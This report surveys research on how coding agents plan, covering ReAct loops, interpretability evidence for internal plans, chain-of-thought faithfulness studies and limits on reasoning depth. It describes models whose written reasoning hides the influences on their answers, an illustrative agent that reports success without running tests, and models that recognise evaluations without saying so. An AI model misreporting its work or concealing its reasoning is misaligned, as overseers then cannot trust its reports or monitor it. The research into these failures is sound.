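# Faithful long-horizon planning by language models under computational constraints

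## What a plan is in a coding agent, and which limits on computation bear on it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes the job or something stops it. The model produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. Long jobs need planning because an early choice, such as deciding which file contains a bug, determines what later steps can achieve. Researchers ask whether the agent follows its plan, and whether the plan it writes down reflects the computation that drives its behaviour. Both questions are harder to answer when tasks take hundreds of steps, and the answers may depend on how much computation the model has available.

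### One small bug

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, walk through a task short enough to follow whole. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the TypeError in a file called main.py. (Python raises a TypeError when code applies an operation to the wrong kind of value, for instance when it tries to add a number to a piece of text.)

Codex first assembles an input from the user's request, a standing block of instructions called the system prompt, and descriptions of the available tools, including one that runs shell commands and one that edits files. The model receives this input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a forward pass, the model runs the whole sequence through its stack of layers once and produces one new token. That token is added to the input for the next forward pass, and the process repeats until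 the response is complete.

The first response in the example contains a remark about reading the file and a tool call, which is a structured request to print main.py. The model cannot execute the request itself, so the harness does. The harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, passing it tool results and managing its history. It adds the file's contents to the input and calls the model again. The second response places the fault on line 42 and requests an edit, and the third requests a run of the tests. In general, the loop ends when a response contains no tool call, and the harness shows that response to the user. Few real tasks are this short. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations on a task is called its trajectory.

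Engineers call this cycle a ReAct loop, short for reasoning and acting, after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* made a small change to earlier agents by letting the model choose to write a "thought" in language as well as take an action in its environment. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so it can affect what happens only as input when the model generates later tokens. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and classed seven of them, including Codex, as running a plain sequential ReAct loop.

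Chain of thought is the broader term for intermediate reasoning that a model writes before an answer or an action. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

### Three kinds of plan, and the actions

Suppose a coding agent has to fix line 42 of main.py, which reads `print("Total: " + count)`, where `count` is a number. Several things in this task could be called a plan.

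A given plan is one that the user or the harness supplies. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that several agents have in their system prompts: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, then validate the patch by running tests. The paper calls such a plan "advisory", since nothing in the harness stops an agent from skipping a phase.

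The model may also produce a written plan, which is a plan it states in text before or while it acts. Codex has a built-in tool for this, `update_plan`, and a ReAct thought can also contain a written plan. Once written, the plan is more text in the context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) use "declared but unenforced" to describe a common arrangement in which the agent can read its plan, but the control loop still selects one action at a time.

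An internal plan is information about later output that is present in the model's activations before the model writes that output, and that helps cause it. Activations are the numbers the model's layers compute during a forward pass. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls this "latent planning" and stresses that tests of behaviour alone cannot detect it. This report assesses the evidence for internal plans later and here only distinguishes them from other kinds of plan.

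Finally there are the actions, the tool calls that the harness executes. Any two of the four can come apart.

| Pair | How they could part in the main.py task |
|---|---|
| Given plan and written plan | The system prompt puts reproducing the bug first; the model's own list starts with an edit to line 42. |
| Given plan and actions | The system prompt includes a validation phase; the agent patches the file and stops. |
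| Written plan and actions | The model lists "run the tests" as its last step, then reports success without running them. |
| Internal plan and given plan | The system prompt puts a reproducing test first; the activations already carry a particular edit and steer the first tool call towards it. |
| Internal plan and written plan | The model writes that it will look for the cause; information about one particular fix is already shaping its output. |
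| Internal plan and actions | The model words its first edit to suit a second one in another file; the run ends before the second edit. |

Anyone with the trajectory can check the first three rows, but checking the rest requires access to the model's activations. Even the written plan may be missing from a trajectory. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built automated judges to score agents' plans and actions, but had to leave out the plan judges for a coding agent whose trajectories contained no explicit plan. It is impossible to tell from the trajectories alone whether such an agent has internal plans.

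### What "the model intends" can mean

People watching an agent work readily say that it intends to fix the bug in a certain way. They may be speaking loosely, or they may be making a claim that an experiment could refute.

In Python, one repair for line 42 is `print(f"Total: {count}")`. The f before the quotation mark makes Python replace anything in braces with its value, so it is useful only if braces follow. Another repair, `print("Total: " + str(count))`, has neither f nor braces. When a model writes the f, its activations plausibly already contain some information about the braces.

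A researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the later braces from the activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a successful prediction would not be enough to show planning. If a model only output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far ahead, though the task needs no planning. Probes also pick up information that a model never uses.

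They define latent planning by what a representation causes. It must cause the model to output a particular token or concept later, and also to write a context that fits that token or concept. This is a stricter standard than merely helping to cause later output. In their counterexample, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop "Austin" from appearing. But the model would have written "is" next anyway, so the representation did not cause the context that precedes "Austin".

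Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn the same idea into a procedure. They use an auxiliary network to split activations into features and look for a feature that points towards a later token. They then subtract that feature at an early position and let the model continue. They call it planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later token, and removes the later token from the output. If a feature matters only immediately before the later token appears, they call it improvisation.

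To apply the test to line 42, researchers would subtract the feature for the braces just before the model writes the f. If the model then writes the `str(count)` version, the earlier representation was a plan. If it still writes the f, and the feature makes a difference only when the model is about to write the brace, the model was improvising.

The procedure is hard to apply to coding agents. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the later token is already in the prompt, because the feature may then reflect attention to the prompt rather than a plan. An agent that has just read main.py has most of the names it is about to use in its prompt, and quite possibly braces as well. Longer-term intentions are even harder to demonstrate. Showing that a model writing a patch intends to run the tests afterwards would require finding a representation of the test run that is active while the model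 writes the patch, then showing that altering it changes what the model does later.

The claim is about which numbers inside a network change which outputs, and it does not assume that the model is conscious.

### Following a plan, reporting it truthfully, and passing the tests

Plan adherence is how closely an agent's actions match a plan it wrote or was given. Faithfulness is how accurately a written plan or written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the agent's behaviour. Most benchmarks measure task success, which is distinct from both.

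Many experiments on coding agents use SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, the system receives a real issue report and the project's code, and must produce a patch. The patch counts as a solution if the tests that failed because of the issue now pass and the tests of existing functions still pass. OpenAI later worked with the benchmark's makers to prepare SWE-bench Verified, a version intended to deal with vague issue descriptions, overly specific tests and complicated set-ups (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024).

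These tests run on the patched code and don't measure how the agent arrived at it. Jimenez and colleagues deliberately allow solutions that differ from the original developers'. An agent that immediately edits line 42 gets the same score as one that first reproduces the error and later validates the repair. The agent that made the immediate edit may have seen the fix in its training data, or been lucky. Rombaut adds that other researchers have found solutions leaked in the issue descriptions.

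Jia and colleagues point out that an agent can also follow a plan exactly when the plan does not solve the user's problem, which is why they score plan quality separately from adherence. Similarly, departing from the plan may be right, for example when main.py turns out to be fine and the bad value comes from another file.

Measuring adherence requires examining the trajectory, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with three bug-fixing runs. In the first, the agent follows the planned order of navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, and solves the issue. In the second, it completes all four phases but starts reproducing the bug before finding the relevant code, so only three phases are in the right relative order. In the third, it goes directly from navigation to the patch and then submits, covering half the plan. A run also scores lower on their measure if it includes phases that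 are not in the plan.

A high score on such a measure shows only that the agent's actions match the plan. A model that has picked up a habit of reading, patching and testing in training will match any plan that lists those steps, whether or not the plan influenced its actions. To test for that influence, researchers have to change or remove the plan and see whether the actions change.

Faithfulness needs different evidence again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so some of the reasoning must appear there. They are equally clear that the written record is incomplete and that other relevant reasoning may stay out of it. Consider a model that writes "read the file, find the cause, patch it" and then does exactly that, when its choice of patch came from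 a memory of the same bug in training. Its adherence is perfect and its account leaves out the thing that mattered. (Terms vary here: what Oota and colleagues call "plan-order faithfulness" is whether steps happen in their declared order, which is a form of adherence.)

### Four limits on computation

The first limit is the number of layers the model can apply per token. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but computation in which each step needs the previous result has to fit into a fixed stack of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this as the longest chain of dependent operations between one readable token and the next. For a standard model with L layers, T tokens of text and activations of width D, the chain grows at most in proportion to L × (log T + log D). This bound roughly doubles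 when the number of layers doubles but barely changes when the text doubles in length. The paper also argues that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits this shallow cannot solve planning problems in general. A model that cannot trace an edit's consequences within one pass may choose an action that suits the last observation but breaks a later step of the plan.

A model can get around this limit by writing. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), it gains depth only by producing a token and taking it back in as input. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore a second limit, which users and developers set through a token budget, a cap on how many tokens the model may use for reasoning, answering or both. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the allowed number of reasoning steps strictly enlarges the class of problems such models can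 solve. If the budget runs out during reasoning, the model has to act on a partly worked-out plan or act without checking the action against the plan.

The third limit is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. In the main.py example, the test output exceeds the usable limit, and the harness responds with compaction, replacing the history with a shorter version. Tirmazi and colleagues also note that reasoning gets worse as the input grows, so the usable window is often much smaller than the official one. A plan that has dropped out of the context, or that is followed by pages of test output, has little influence on the next action.

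The last limit is on the number of actions. Anthropic's developer documentation describes an agent that runs some failing tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. A cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. Developers can cap spending instead, and Anthropic notes that without any limit the loop runs until the model finishes. Reaching a cap cuts off the plan's last steps, which in bug fixing are usually validation.

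The limits also trade off against one another. Written reasoning makes up for a shallow forward pass, but it uses up the token budget, and it also takes up space in the context window if the harness keeps it in the history. More actions give the agent more chances to check its work, but each one adds output to the window.

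## Evidence of plans inside a model, and whether its written plans report them

### The rhyme experiment

The best-known evidence for an internal plan comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, to complete a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have started with any plausible words and looked for a rhyme only at the last one, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the rest of the line to lead up to it.

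To find out which, they trained a second network to imitate the model's layers using 30 million features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or sound. They traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". An important group was active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

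The second network only approximates the first, so a trace like this is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The words before the ending also changed. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison in the original line, and without them the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". This kind of steering had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

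This meets Hanna and Ameisen's later strict definition of planning, because the early representation shaped both the ending and the words leading to it. How often this happens is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the other poems or their tool had missed the plan. They present the poem as an existence proof and say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

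*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and stronger model, when given the same couplet. The researchers had trained one copy of the model to turn an activation into a short text and another copy to turn the text back into an activation. The text for the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"), so the edit did not give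 the model a fully coherent alternative plan.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

Both experiments changed the activations and observed the output. Training a probe takes much less compute, but it only shows that information is present in the activations. *Where's the Plan?* applied both methods to couplets in three families of open models, and the two methods gave different results.

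The probes were linear classifiers used to predict the second line's rhyme word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did far better in couplets than in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the line break were also more accurate than probes at the next position, and this gap grew with model size, from 0.11 for the smallest Gemma-3 model (1 billion parameters) to 0.38 for the largest (27 billion). The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear gap, but the largest ones tested, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, did. This suggests that large models in all three families plan their rhymes as Haiku does.

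The second method, activation patching, runs the model on two first lines with different rhymes, copies the activation at one position and layer from one run into the other, and checks whether the second line now takes the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the line-break activation had almost no effect at any layer, while copying the activation at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at every layer. None of the smaller models in those two families relied on the line break either. All of these models attend to the rhyme word throughout the second line. The information at the line break may be there only because that position attends to the word just before it.

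Gemma-3-27B is the exception. Its rhyme depends on the last word in early layers and on the line break from around layer 30. Patching at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples (95% interval: 48% to 78%), a rough estimate because it is based on five pairs of prompts. Most of the transfer from the last word to the line break runs through five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Patching only the path through those heads recovered about 90% of the full effect.

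If the rhyme is available in two places, patching one of them may have no effect because the model can still use the other. A null result therefore supports only the conclusion that these models don't depend on the copy at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a compatible result for Qwen3 with a different method. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. In the circuits they traced, the model does little planning when it starts the second line, and retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second.

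The same models do plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3-14B usually wrote "an", and switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to teach a model to prepare for later words, because the training text supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have written different ones. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output may do more to teach this. They did not test this, but if they are right, results from small, lightly trained models could understate how much today's coding agents plan ahead.

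### Plans in code

In a program, as in rhyming verse, an early token often makes sense only in view of a later one. Nainani and colleagues looked for internal plans in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used the first 60 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark that the instruction-tuned version solved.

In one exercise, the model must write a program that finds the largest number a list of digits can form. Its solution begins by sorting the list with `digits.sort()`. A feature that promotes the token `sort` is already active while the model processes the indentation just before `digits`. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote `max` instead of `digits`. The resulting program began with `max_num =`, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

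The feature counts as a plan because it meets two criteria. Every feature adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, and projecting that direction onto the vocabulary ranks tokens by how much the feature promotes them. The first criterion, future-token encoding, requires the later token to be near the top of this ranking. The second, precursor influence, is the subtraction test from the previous section.

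In another exercise, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python takes an extra argument containing the index `1`. The comma that introduces this argument comes eight tokens before the `1`, and a feature for the `1` is active before the model writes that comma. When the feature is suppressed, the model closes the bracket without adding the argument, so the code sorts by the wrong element.

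These plans extend only a few tokens ahead, yet they determine which algorithm the program uses. In each case, the experiment identified a representation of one token. It did not show whether the activations also represented the loop that builds the number after the sort.

Of the 60 exercises, 13 met the criteria for planning, 11 counted as improvisation, and 36 received neither label. Some cases were undecidable because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because the intervention reduced the output to nonsense, so 13 may be an undercount. Nainani and colleagues found no rule that predicts when the model plans. The same model finished the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", and the criteria detected no plan.

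Internal plans can also be wrong. The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. One exercise it failed was to compute the *n*-th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Some of its features pointed towards the 2 in that formula, and others towards a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right answer, so the correct plan was present in the activations but a competing plan had overridden it.

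### How far the information reaches, and how it changes during writing

The distance seems to depend on what a task demands, quite apart from how many dependent steps a model can work out without writing. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. They measured how much the activations over the prompt had in common with those from which the model later produced each output token. Their measure was mutual information:

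I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The mutual information between A and B is zero if knowing A doesn't help predict B, and it grows as knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Raw activations have too many dimensions for this calculation, so an auxiliary network first sorted them into a limited set of codes.

On sentences from a formal grammar, where local rules largely determine the next token, the information that the prompt activations shared with later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. It persisted on a path-finding task, in which the model received the connections of a small graph in random order and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For routes of four nodes, the prompt activations shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, even though the model had to write the second one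 later. This pattern is consistent with working backwards from the goal.

Each graph also contained two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the ordinarily trained model found a correct route, its prompt activations had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct route it didn't write as with the decoy. For six-node routes, the ratio dropped to 1.45. So an unused alternative can remain in the activations, and a written plan that lists one route would leave it out. However, the study included no interventions and does not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. It does not show that the models used the second route for anything.

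An internal plan may also shift while the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation for why information about later output so often looks short-range. They treat the model as if it were inferring a whole response *s* from the text so far, *I*:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Here P(s) stands for what responses to this sort of task usually look like, and P(I | s) for how well a response fits this particular prompt. Human-written prompts differ from the text a model produces, so P(I | s) is uncertain at first and P(s) dominates. As the model's output accumulates, the context looks more like its own language, P(I | s) becomes sharper, and the plan moves towards a response that fits the prompt. The early plan predicts later tokens poorly because it was based mostly on P(s).

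In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row, in 69 sequences with different starting heights. Regressions then predicted later guesses from the models' activations. Accuracy fell steeply as the predicted guess got further away. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, the third guess ahead, accuracy rose as the sequence went on, and the share of variance explained reached nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

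The account predicts this result, but sequences that became repetitive would produce it too. The models always output their most likely token, which encourages repetition, so Hanna and Ameisen's objection about predictable number sequences applies in full.

The second experiment compared the models' continuations with a known mean. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and had to continue the series with 64 more. They then continued again from their own 64 numbers alone. The experiment used seven means from −50 to 50, with 100 repetitions each. The first continuations tended to start too low and then recover. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own.

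The full results are more mixed. Llama's two starting points differed significantly for five of the seven means, and its own output moved the start closer to the truth for three of those and further away for two. None of Qwen's seven differences was significant. Yan and colleagues note that they have not tested free text. If their account carries over to free text, it bears on coding agents, which tend to write their plans early, when the context is mostly other people's text. Neither experiment resembles the later stages of an agent's work, when its context fills up with test output, file contents and its own writing.

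### Whether written reasoning reports the computation

Models do not always describe their internal computation accurately, so learning their plans can require examining that computation directly. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out that it must end in 5. Asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do arithmetic by a separate process. But the model gave this explanation after it had answered, and reasoning written beforehand could be more faithful because it can affect the answer.

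The standard test of such reasoning uses hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. When Chen and colleagues ran the test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). These rates are low even though both are reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly better at mentioning such cues than non-reasoning models.

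Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest of them from early 2026, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of those its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Neither did the length of the reasoning, although cutting a model's reasoning short is a different matter. The kind of hint made a large difference:

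| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

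The models were least likely to report deferring to someone or to an answer presented as their own earlier one. In the main.py task, the closest equivalent would be a user remarking that the bug is probably on line 42. An agent might go straight to that line because of the remark, then write as though it had found the line by reading the code.

The rise from 39% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 between the two studies is not evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the hosted model may have changed. A different way of scoring the same 10,276 cases gives an overall rate of 82.6%. A model that mentions the hint has disclosed one influence on its answer, but the rest of its reasoning may still be inaccurate.

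By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A user who sees only an agent's final answer would miss most of these admissions.

Choosing a tool is closer to what coding agents do than answering a quiz. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, and in some cases the probes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction that encodes the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision flipped, the model often wrote reasoning that supported the new choice, which looks more like justification than deliberation.

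Training can apparently lead a model to make its decision during its reasoning rather than beforehand. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision from the prompt activations almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the same model was about to reason first, a probe at the same position scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 achieved using the text alone. The decision became predictable from the activations only near the end of the reasoning.

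A carelessly designed probe that appears to read a model's final answer early could instead be detecting the option the model is about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates these two signals. Its probe did not find the final answer early in a reasoning model answering multiple-choice questions. However, one of the experiment's controls failed, and the paper excludes that experiment from its main claim, so the result is useful mainly as a caution about probes.

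### The missing comparison for whole programs

During realistic coding work, researchers have found information in a model's activations that the model did not write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, text explanations of Claude's activations indicated that the model recognised it was being evaluated, though it wrote almost nothing about this. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations. The explanations sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic relies on recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation. Recognising a test is also different from having a plan for the patch.

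Nobody has yet extracted an internal plan for a whole program from a model and compared it with the plan the model wrote. To do so, researchers would have to examine the model as it writes its plan, find representations of the files it will edit, the order of the edits and the final test run, and confirm each one by intervention.

Current tools are far from being able to check an agent's written plans against its internal ones over a long trajectory. For a prompt of just 100 tokens, Gemma-2-2B has more than 40 million combinations of feature, layer and position, and Nainani and colleagues must filter out nearly all of them before testing for plans. Anthropic's method generates hundreds of tokens of explanation for each activation, which makes it impractical to apply to every token of a long trajectory. So when an agent writes "run the tests" as the last step of its plan and never runs them,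 researchers cannot tell whether its activations ever contained a plan to do so.

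## How far ahead a model can plan with and without written reasoning

The internal plans described so far reached a few tokens ahead, and most concerned a single word. A program needs a chain of decisions, each dependent on the one before. The number of layers in a model is the first limit on how much of that chain it can work out before it writes anything.

### Why a forward pass runs out of steps

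In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads what the layer below computed for the current token and for earlier ones. Results move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down, so a chain of dependent steps cannot continue past the top layer within a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that only a written token carries a result from a late layer back to the lowest one.

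Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the size of this limit, counted as before in dependent operations between readable tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each activation vector, and S the number of tokens. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 values per vector and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Each operation counted in this depth combines only two numbers, and multiplying a vector by a matrix takes about a dozen of them in a row. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in open models, and that no open reasoning model exceeds 17,000. Developers have lengthened computations mostly by having models write more.

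A model can plan more steps ahead in one pass than it has layers, because a layer can do more than one step's worth of work. Suppose a model has to find out whether A leads to D, given that A leads to B, B to C and C to D. One layer can record at A that it leads to B and, at the same time, record at C that it leads to D. If each later layer combines the record at A with the record at the point A is known to reach, and does the same for every other point in parallel, the distance covered can double with each layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers (k at least 3) can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead when it searches a network of this kind, which means 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight.

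Their proof shows that suitable weights exist if the layers are wide enough, but not that ordinary training would find them for the longer horizons.

### The star graph

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured what training does find. They needed a task in which a model can't choose its first move well without looking several steps ahead, and they used star graphs, in which several equally long branches leave one central point. Here is a small one with three branches of three steps each:

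```
5 – 2 – 9 – 4
5 – 8 – 1 – 6
5 – 3 – 7 – 0
```

The model receives only a list of the connections in random order (1–6, 5–3, 9–4, 8–1, 7–0, 5–2, 3–7, 5–8, 2–9), followed by the start, 5, and the target, 6. It does not see this drawing. It must immediately answer with the first point after 5 on the path to 6.

The candidates are 2, 8 and 3. Each has exactly two connections and begins a branch of the same length, and the researchers shuffle the numbers for every graph, so the model can identify the right candidate only by finding which branch ends at the target. Working backwards from the target, 6 connects to 1, 1 connects to 8, and 8 connects to 5, so the answer is 8. To make the task one step deeper, the researchers add one point to every branch. They start at three steps because with two, the model could name the point next to the target.

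A model that picks a neighbour of 5 at random is right a third of the time here, and half the time with two branches. The researchers therefore rescale accuracy:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten.

Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, with only the correct first move as its target. This makes the training signal all or nothing, since a model that traces two of three steps correctly does no better than one that guesses. A depth counted as within reach if the model beat guessing, by a strict statistical test, for at least one of five branch counts.

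| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o is enormously larger than the toy transformer but could plan only two steps further ahead. Larger models improved mainly in how many branches they could handle. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved three-step graphs with ten branches, on which the toy model failed.

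Adding one step usually reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy from near-perfect to chance, and the training curves suggest why. A model first learns to name any neighbour of the start node. It then either jumps to near-perfect accuracy or memorises its training graphs and stays at chance on new ones.

GPT-5.4 declined more gradually. With examples in the prompt, it was almost perfect at four steps, its skill at six steps ranged from 0.36 to 0.76 depending on the number of branches, and at seven it was slightly but detectably better than guessing. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for this model, so seven steps may understate how far it could plan with training.

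Models trained on five-step graphs still beat guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, but models trained only on six, seven or eight steps never did. The layers could therefore run the longer computation, but training on the longer problems alone did not lead models to discover it. On graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from choosing a point on the correct branch but too far along it, because the model had begun tracing back from the target and stopped too soon.

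Then the researchers let models write the backward trace (6, 1, 8 in the example) before answering. The models learned to solve twenty-step graphs, the deepest in the experiment, within 20 training updates. When a model writes out each intermediate point, every step is a single lookup that training can correct.

### Small models that plan further

An earlier result seems to contradict the ceiling. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a transformer with only six layers to name the next point on a route through a network, also without writing out intermediate steps. The model was nearly perfect at every distance up to twenty steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis accept the result and cite it as near-perfect planning over at least fifteen steps.

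The training data explains the difference. Saparov and colleagues generated 883 million problems, with equal shares at every distance from one step to twenty. A model can learn the short problems first and then extend the same method to longer ones, so the mixture works as a curriculum even though nobody arranged the problems in order. When the researchers traced the computation in their trained models, they found the doubling described above, in which each layer merges the sets of reachable points found by earlier layers.

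*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer that determines whether two points in a network are connected. With L layers, it can handle networks in which the shortest route between any two connected points is at most 3^L steps. The model learns the correct method when its training networks are within that limit, but networks that exceed it lead the model to learn a shortcut based on how many connections each point has.

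*The Depth Ceiling* measures how many steps ahead a model learns to plan when training corrects only its final answer. Its eight-layer toy transformer learned to plan three steps ahead, as did versions with 16 and 32 layers. By Ma and Sojoudi's construction, an eight-layer transformer can look 33 steps ahead if it is wide enough.

Even with a good curriculum, a model may not be able to plan a whole program silently. Saparov and colleagues' models learned the task less often as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better on graphs of 31 points. Writing out the search didn't solve the problem. Their written version was a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up, so the model has to track where it has been and choose among untried branches. Tracing a star graph back from its target requires no such choices, because the path never forks. Writing removes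 the limit on sequential steps, but a model still has to learn which step to write next.

Neither group tested code, but software probably falls between the two experiments. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis note that real code contains local clues that a star graph lacks, which could help training get past the bottleneck. Training data also contains many short dependencies as well as long ones.

The limit on planning without written reasoning may also be rising. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, six months after the GPT-5.4 version in the experiment. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, describes a design called recurrent depth, in which the model runs the same layers more than once before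 it writes a token. This would directly lengthen the chain of operations.

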